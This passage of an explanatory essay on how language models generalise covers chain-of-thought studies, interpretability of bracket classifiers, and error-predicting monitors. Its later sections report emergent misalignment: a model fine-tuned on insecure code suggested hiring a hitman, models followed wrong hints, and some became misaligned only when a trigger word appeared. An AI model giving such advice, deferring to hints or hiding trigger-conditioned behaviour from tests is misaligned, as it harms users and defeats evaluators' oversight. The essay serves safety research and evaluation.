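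Adding about 0.015% of data with the new combination was also enough for the models to start generalising to it. For four-letter strings, that would be roughly 70 of the 456,976 possibilities. So few examples would probably not have helped unless the models already had most of what the new combination requires.

### When short chains are enough

Under other conditions, chains of thought extend well beyond their training, according to Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. Their theory assumes that the complete task never appears in training but each of its $T$ steps does. With $R_i$ for the expected loss on step $i$ when all earlier steps are correct, they prove that

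$$R_{\text{final}} \le \frac{Bk}{\ln 2} \sum_{i=1}^{T} R_i$$

where $k$ is the number of tokens per step and $B$ is the largest possible loss. If the model always writes its likeliest token, the final answer can be wrong only if some step goes wrong. The chance of failure is therefore at most the sum of the chances at each step, so ten steps that each fail 1% of the time produce at most 10% failures. The constant appears because a model that picks a wrong token gave the right one a probability of at most one half, which costs at least $\ln 2$.

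The model uses the same function for every step, so all the training examples help it learn that function. With $n$ examples for each of $T$ steps, the part of the bound that comes from limited data grows like $\sqrt{T/n}$ instead of $T/\sqrt{n}$. If the steps differ from those in training, the bound gains a term for each step, so it is weak when every written state is unfamiliar.

For their experiments, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on strings of six Greek letters with five operations, such as reversing a string or doubling each letter. The number of training steps was about the same in every row:

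| Training chains | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Three steps | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three and five steps | 100.0% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| Three and five steps, answers only | 51.0% | 26.6% | 12.2% | 5.7% |

In another test, one operation appeared in training only by itself. Models that wrote their steps still solved 67% to 87% of nine-step problems, depending on the operation. Here too, accuracy fell when the written steps left out the state (the current input and the remaining operations), dropping from an average of 85.4% to 67.6% on seven-step problems.

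Zhao and colleagues' models failed on two operations, whereas these models succeeded on nine. Scale cannot explain the difference, because Qwen3 4B is smaller than both of the pretrained models that failed. The written steps don't explain it either, because both groups of models wrote down the current string and the remaining operations. A more likely cause is the variety of the training data. Three-step chains drawn from five operations allow 125 combinations, and learning a separate response to each is harder than learning to apply whichever operation comes next. Zhao and colleagues' models saw at most three combinations in these tests. Li and Webb likewise found that small networks were more likely to develop roles when their training data were more varied.

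The successful models do not apply their steps perfectly, either. The model trained on single steps solved 91.8% of three-step problems. If every step were equally likely to fail, it would solve about 77% of nine-step problems, but it solved 22.3%. Its steps became less reliable as chains grew, perhaps because longer chains contain longer lists of remaining operations and, after repeated doubling, longer strings. A program that applied an operation to whatever string it received would not become less reliable on longer chains.

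Liang and colleagues also tested school mathematics. Training on written solutions raised Qwen2.5 3B's score on GSM8K from 64.4% to 79.2%, while training on answers alone lowered it to 19.4%. These results are weaker evidence of generalisation because the training problems came from a collection closely related to GSM8K.

### Whether the written steps cause the answer

A model could write plausible steps and reach its answer without using them. In the most direct test in these studies, Nadgir and colleagues gave their equation solvers a correct solution up to some point and then inserted an equation from a different problem. The models trained to write every equation usually went on to solve the inserted one, even though the original question was still in the prompt, so the written state controls the answer in these models. Models that wrote equations less often were less likely to follow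 the inserted one.

The model that never wrote equations reached 16.6% of its correct answers through incorrect operations without interference, and up to 35% with random operations. Zhao and colleagues also cite 2023 experiments by Tamera Lanham and others, in which final answers often stayed the same after the researchers falsified or removed intermediate steps.

If a model gives the same answer after one of its written steps is falsified, it may have found the answer in a single pass and written the steps without using them, or it may have detected the false step and corrected it. Removing all the steps distinguishes these possibilities better than falsifying one. Models can often still answer easy questions when the steps are removed. Written steps are most likely to matter when a task is too long for a single pass, so results from easy questions can't be assumed to hold for hard ones.

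### Proofs that a program can check

For some chains of reasoning, nobody needs to know how the model produced them in order to decide whether they are valid. Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs, and a small program called its kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. A proof of the Barbara syllogism looks like this:

```
theorem barbara {α : Type} (A B C : α → Prop)
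    (h₁ : ∀ x, A x → B x) (h₂ : ∀ x, B x → C x) :
    ∀ x, A x → C x :=
  fun x a => h₂ x (h₁ x a)
```

The second line contains the premises and the third the conclusion. The proof, in the last line, takes any $x$ and a proof $a$ that $x$ is an A, uses the first premise to show that $x$ is a B, then uses the second to show that $x$ is a C. Lean accepts this proof whether the terms stand for labradors, unicorns or anything else. It would not accept a proof of "some A are C" from the same premises, because they do not imply that any A exists.

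A proof that passes a formal check is a valid deduction whether a logician, a search program or a language model wrote it. The check covers the formal statement, so someone still has to make sure that the statement means what the author claims, and that the proof adds no unwanted assumptions and leaves no gaps. Translation into formal language can go wrong even in short arguments, as it did in the SemEval competition when a sentence about humans made of glass lost a negation.

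In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with Lean proofs. According to The Next Web, OpenAI cautioned that the results without a formal proof could contain errors. Readers have to check the written arguments for those results themselves, because a fluent chain of thought doesn't show that a result is correct.

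A valid proof does not show how the model found its steps. A system that guessed many proofs and kept only those that Lean accepted would also output only valid deductions. Random guessing would rarely find a long proof, since ten options at each of 50 steps give $10^{50}$ possible sequences. A model that regularly finds long proofs must therefore choose its steps far better than chance, but it could do so by applying general rules or by extrapolating from the proofs in its training data.

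## Predicting behaviour outside the training distribution

In their pure forms, the geometric and symbolic accounts make these predictions about unfamiliar inputs:

| What changes | If the model extrapolates from familiar text | If the model applies a rule to roles |
|---|---|---|
| The subject matter, with the form kept | Accuracy falls as the subject becomes rarer in training text | Accuracy stays the same |
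| The items in known roles, such as an invented noun in a syllogism | Accuracy depends on how closely the new item resembles items that filled the role before | Accuracy stays the same if the model can tell the item apart from the others |
| The length of the problem | Accuracy drops at lengths that were rare in training | Each step stays as reliable as before, until the model runs out of layers or memory |
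| Whether logic agrees with familiar associations | Errors lean towards the familiar answer | Errors are equally common either way |

Using the table requires knowing which column describes a particular model on a particular task. The training data are often not enough to determine this, because several solutions fit them.

### One training set, several rules

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as true or false. Every true string in training, such as `(())`, had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, meaning that no bracket closed before it had opened. Every false string, such as `(()))`, broke both rules. A model could therefore classify the training strings perfectly by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. Strings such as `)(`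 separate the two rules, because the counts are equal but the nesting is wrong.

The models had one to three layers and differed in their number of attention heads, weight decay, initial weights and order of training examples. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the familiar kind. But on 1,000 strings like )(, 66 models followed the counting rule every time, while 28 gave the answer that the nesting rule requires at least 90% of the time. Another 18 based their answers only on the first bracket. They cannot have used this shortcut on familiar strings, because it would have misjudged half of the false ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from early training and that the network suppresses it only on familiar inputs.

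With all other settings fixed, changing the initial weights or the order of the training examples could change accuracy on the unfamiliar strings by more than 90 percentage points. Knowing every training example would therefore not have been enough to predict what a given model would do. Knowing that the model followed an exact rule would not have been enough either, because counting and nesting are both exact rules.

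*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar problem in machine translation. A model may use a person's profession as a proxy for gender, or it may use gender directly. Both interpretations hold up when researchers repeat the analysis, so researchers can decide between them only by testing their different predictions on new data.

### Predicting the rule from attention patterns

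Li and colleagues then tried to predict each model's rule from its attention on familiar strings alone. They looked for heads that distinguish positions where more brackets have closed than opened, which a model has to detect to check the nesting. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head followed the nesting rule on more than half of the unfamiliar strings. But of the models that followed the rule on more than half of these strings, only 68% had such a head.

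To test the method on models that had played no part in developing it, they measured how well it ranked them. The score, called AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen model that follows the nesting rule ranks above a randomly chosen one that does not, so 0.5 is chance:

| Basis of the prediction | Similar models already tested | New combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a nesting head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
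| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Researchers who have already tested many models with the same settings can best predict a new model's rule from those settings. The model's attention patterns become useful when the settings are new, as they usually are for developers of large models.

Attention heads that predict a model's use of the nesting rule do not always help the model follow it. When Li and colleagues forced all heads to spread their attention evenly, models with one type of nesting head followed the rule less often, as expected, but models with another type followed it more often. Attention in the second group had therefore been making the models less likely to follow the rule it predicted. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads may be a side effect of learning the rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

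Flattening the attention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. The two effects were weakly correlated (0.24). A component that seems unimportant when researchers intervene on familiar inputs may therefore matter a great deal on others, so circuits found in pretrained models may not fully explain behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

In a second task, 79 transformers learned to turn English statements into questions. A model that finds the main verb turns "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into "Does my dog …", while one that moves the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my dog …". An attention pattern again predicted which rule a model used, with a score of 0.76, but removing the pattern had almost no effect. In both tasks the researchers knew the candidate rules in advance and could train dozens of models or more, and neither is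 normally possible with a commercial system.

### Predicting a single answer from a causal mechanism

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer a particular question correctly. One of their five tasks uses sentences like "Alice and Bob went to the shop, and Bob gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Alice". The model solves such sentences with a variable that records whether the right name came first or second. To locate this variable, they used a form of activation patching that copies only the part of an activation along a few directions. They searched for the directions where this copying changes the answer in the way that changing the variable should.

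Their more successful method, counterfactual simulation, tests this variable on an unfamiliar prompt, such as the same kind of sentence in another language. Suppose the model answers with the first name. The researchers copy the position part of its activations on this prompt into several familiar prompts that the model normally gets right. If the model then gives the first name in all of them, the mechanism was probably working normally, and the answer to the unfamiliar prompt is probably right.

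The other method, value probing, trains a linear classifier to read the variable's value and uses the classifier's confidence as the forecast. An activation halfway between "first" and "second" gives low confidence, which suggests an error. But a linear classifier can be very confident about an activation far from both groups, which may be one reason this method did worse.

For comparison, Huang and colleagues used the probability that the model gave to its own answer, and a probe trained at the last token of the prompt to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They changed each task in two ways that should not affect the solution. The scores below, for one change per task, are the probability that a right answer ranks above a wrong one:

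| Task and change | Model's confidence | Last-token probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? New currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Who received the drink? Another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, with new worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam, with distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
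| Following an instruction, with new wording | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten tests. It outperformed the model's own confidence by a large margin for prices and names, where researchers know the variables, and by a small margin for the exam, where they know little more than the multiple-choice format. Prediction from a mechanism thus worked best on tasks that the model solves with something like a symbolic variable.

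The near-perfect score for names may be inflated, because Huang and colleagues say that they can take the expected position either from the prompt or from the model's answer, and the prompt already determines which answer is right. These methods also need the model's activations on the new prompt, so a developer could use them to monitor a model in use but not to predict beforehand which prompts will cause errors.

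Huang and colleagues conclude that only features a model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. The bracket models are a counterexample, because a head that suppressed a rule still predicted that rule. The results may differ because the two groups predicted different things. A side effect of learning can identify a model's rule, while detecting an error on one prompt depends on whether the mechanism worked on that prompt. Li and colleagues also mention a successful forecast based on a mechanism. Wes Gurnee and others used a model's attention patterns to construct a "visual illusion" that caused a specific failure.

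### Probes and directions that fail on new data

On familiar sentences about names, Huang and colleagues' last-token probe scored 0.822. The score fell to 0.607 when they changed the language and to 0.444, no better than chance, when they rephrased the sentences. Training the probe on the directions for the position variable helped, but its score still fell from 0.914 to 0.665 with the new wording. Many places in the network contained information that predicted errors on familiar prompts, but very few remained useful on new ones.

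Steering has the same weakness. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which features that affected a model's output on one kind of data did not reliably do so on another. In their own experiments, a quarter of the nesting heads of one type switched their attention to the opposite set of positions on unfamiliar strings. A label such as "nesting head" or "truth direction" therefore describes what a component does on the data researchers tested, and they have to check it again on other data.

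### Narrow training with broad effects

The experiments so far hold a model fixed and change its inputs. Developers also need to predict how further training will change a model's behaviour on unrelated inputs. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reported that training a model to write insecure code could make it harmful in general. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke et al., 2026) describes these experiments and later ones. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. For example, when a user said she had had enough of her husband,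 it suggested hiring a hitman. With the later GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%.

The flawed code alone was not enough to cause this. When users in the training data asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class, the fine-tuned model did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the content of its answers.

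Similarity to the training data also mattered. In another experiment, GPT-4o fine-tuned on number sequences from a model told to be evil gave more misaligned answers when the form of a question resembled the number task. Models trained on insecure code were likewise more misaligned when they had to answer in the form of a Python program. Extrapolation from the training examples would explain this dependence on format, but it would need further assumptions to explain the effect of stated intent.

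The contrast between insecure and educational code does not appear in every model. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B on the same two kinds of data. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version. If intent explained the misalignment, the insecure code should have produced more of it.

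### Forecasting a change in character

Runjin Chen and others proposed in 2025 that directions in activation space, which they call persona vectors, represent character traits such as malice or sycophancy (agreeing with users regardless of the facts). *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes how to compute one. The model answers prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it, and another model removes answers that are incoherent or do not fit the prompt. The persona vector $v$ is the mean activation for answers that show the trait minus the mean activation for answers that do not. Adding $v$ to the model's activations as it writes should strengthen the trait, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes subtracting it to suppress a trait that training has introduced.

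The same vector can help to screen training data. Let $h(a_i)$ be the average activation while the model reads the training answer to prompt $i$, and $h(a_i')$ the average for the answer that the model would have written itself. Projecting the difference onto the persona vector gives

$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}\cdot\left[h(a_i) - h(a_i')\right]$$

If the training answers average 3.1 along the malice direction and the model's own answers average 1.2, the shift of 1.9 suggests that training will make the model more malicious. The model's own answers serve as a baseline because a crime story may score high on malice whoever writes it. But the projection measures how the model represents the data before training, and training may teach the model something else, such as being malicious only when prompted to be.

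Nadaf tried to forecast the change from the gradient instead. He measured a margin $M$, the average log-probability of misaligned answers minus that of aligned ones, on questions unrelated to the training data. He then calculated whether the first training step $u$ would raise it:

$$R = \nabla M \cdot u$$

Across groups of questions, $R$ had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with the change in the margin over up to 375 steps, so it accounted for roughly 60% of the variation.

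This result is less useful for screening than it sounds, because $R$ mostly predicted which questions had margins that moved easily under any training. Its values for insecure and educational code had a correlation of 0.99 across question groups. When Nadaf compared datasets, ordinary harmless conversation pointed slightly more towards misalignment than insecure code did (cosines of 0.023 and 0.019), so a screen that ranked datasets by this number would have flagged the harmless conversation first.

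Some other evidence suggests that a model's state before training affects the outcome. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that activations on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned the answers would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted activations on training and test prompts in similar directions. But the effects of narrow fine-tuning may be unusually easy to predict, so such forecasts may do worse with more varied training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) finds that narrow fine-tuning adds a readable bias to a model's activations and suggests that this comes from overfitting.

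Persona vectors can also change during training. In the open model OLMo-3 7B, Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract some of them after only 0.22% of pretraining. These early vectors had a cosine of about 0.3 with the final ones, an angle of more than 70 degrees, yet they could still steer the finished model. An early direction can therefore remain usable even after the best direction for the trait has moved considerably. A fixed vector might miss part of a change in character, or register a change when the only difference is in how the model represents the trait.

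Reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for good answers, can change traits that the reward does not mention. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that one can judge from the answers alone, the change in its average level $T$ after one update is

$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

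where $s$ scores the trait in an answer and $\omega$ is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. Suppose half of a model's answers follow a user's hint ($s = 1$) and half do not ($s = 0$). If an update multiplies the probability of the first half by 1.2 and of the second by 0.8, the covariance is $0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1$, and the share of answers that follow the hint rises from 50% to 60%.

Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic with hints and rewarded only correct answers. When at least half of the training hints were right, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in the test. This makes sense because a hint that is right half the time beats a random choice among four options. The equation matched the change closely, but $\omega$ can be calculated only after the update, so the equation explains each step without forecasting it. A developer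 could still check before training whether an unwanted trait correlates with high rewards.

### Movement along a direction or inference about an author

Nadaf distinguishes two explanations of emergent misalignment. On the inference account, the model treats the training data as evidence about who would write it, and revises a general representation of the author. On the accumulation account, training changes weights that help with the narrow task, and some of these weights also happen to affect unrelated behaviour.

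A simple calculation shows how the inference account would work. Suppose 1% of possible authors are malicious and write insecure code 90% of the time, while the others do so 5% of the time. After $n$ insecure answers, the log-odds that the author is malicious are

$$\log\frac{0.01}{0.99} + n\,\log\frac{0.90}{0.05}$$

The probability rises from 1% to 15% after one answer, 77% after two and 98% after three. If users had asked for insecure code, both kinds of author would have written it, so the second logarithm would be close to zero and the probability would hardly change. This matches the results for GPT-4o.

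In this formula, every example adds the same amount to the log-odds, about 2.9. A network that represented the log-odds along a direction could therefore carry out the inference by adding the same vector each time. Extrapolation along a direction and inference about an author can then describe the same process. The two descriptions differ only if the direction also responds to things that are not evidence about the author.

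Several findings favour this kind of inference. Nadaf had Qwen2.5 14B, before any fine-tuning, read identical answers after prompts that described the speaker as reckless or careful. The resulting differences in activations overlapped strongly across four unrelated subjects, so the model already had a shared representation of the speaker's character. Fine-tuning on a fixed amount of bad advice spread over the four subjects caused more misalignment than combining separate fine-tunes would explain. One would expect this if someone who gives bad advice about everything is more likely to have a bad character than someone who gives it about one subject. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found an internal feature that can steer a model towards misalignment and that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters.

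Removing the shared representation throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the original model raised them to as much as 45.4%. The second result is better evidence, because the removal also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, giving bad advice, and that alone would explain why it did not generalise.

Other evidence fits the inference account less well. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that number sequences from a misaligned model can make another model misaligned, even after researchers remove numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A person could hardly infer a malicious author from the remaining numbers, though a model might detect statistical traces that people miss. The dependence on question format and the reversed result for educational code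 in Qwen also suggest that inference about the author is not the full explanation. Both processes probably contribute, in proportions that vary between models.

### Whether extrapolating systems are predictable and controllable

Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues conclude from their account of context-directed extrapolation that language models' abilities are predictable and controllable. Emergent misalignment is compatible with this account, since the training data could make the model draw on what it had learned from malicious text. But Betley and colleagues discovered the effect unexpectedly, and they call for a science that can predict when narrow training will have such effects. An account does not make models predictable if it can accommodate results only after they are known.

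The bracket experiments are a more direct problem, because models trained on the same examples behaved in opposite ways on new strings. Even someone who knew all the relevant regularities in the training data would have needed to test each model or look inside it to predict its behaviour. Extrapolation also doesn't guarantee control. Nadaf tried three ways of editing the weights of misaligned models after training, and the disposition remained each time. He succeeded only by intervening during training, which also kept the models from learning the narrow lesson.

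Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues focused mainly on abilities that appear when a user supplies examples. Their conclusion is more plausible for these abilities, because the user can change the examples and see what happens. In general, though, extrapolation alone does not make a system predictable. An extrapolating system is predictable if one knows which regularities it will continue, just as a rule-following system is predictable if one knows its rules.

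### What safety evaluations have to measure

To predict average accuracy on new inputs, evaluators need a representative sample of those inputs with known answers. About 1,000 questions give an estimate within roughly three percentage points, but only for that kind of input. Evaluators must also test the model that people will use, because the same model trained from different initial weights might have learned a different rule. If no sample is available, internal signs of a rule can help, as they did for bracket models with new settings.

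Predicting whether a single answer is right requires a monitor that works while the model is in use, and a good ranking score doesn't show that a monitor will do so. Huang and colleagues tested equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but errors are much rarer in many applications. Suppose 1% of 10,000 answers are wrong, and a monitor flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. It will flag 80 wrong answers and 1,980 right ones, so only about 4% of its warnings will be justified. Evaluators therefore need to measure false alarms at a realistic error rate, on inputs unlike those used to build the monitor.

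Detecting a change in disposition requires asking the model questions unrelated to the training data, both before and after training. The result depends heavily on which questions are chosen. According to Nadaf, the model that gave misaligned answers to 20% of the selected questions did so on only 6% of a broader set of 48. Evaluators should also ask some questions in the format of the training data, where Betley and colleagues found stronger effects. Measuring rare behaviour takes far larger samples than measuring average accuracy. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times, a test with 1,000 answers has less than a 10% chance of including one. Betley and colleagues also produced models that were misaligned only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a specific word. A test without the trigger would miss this misalignment however many questions it included.
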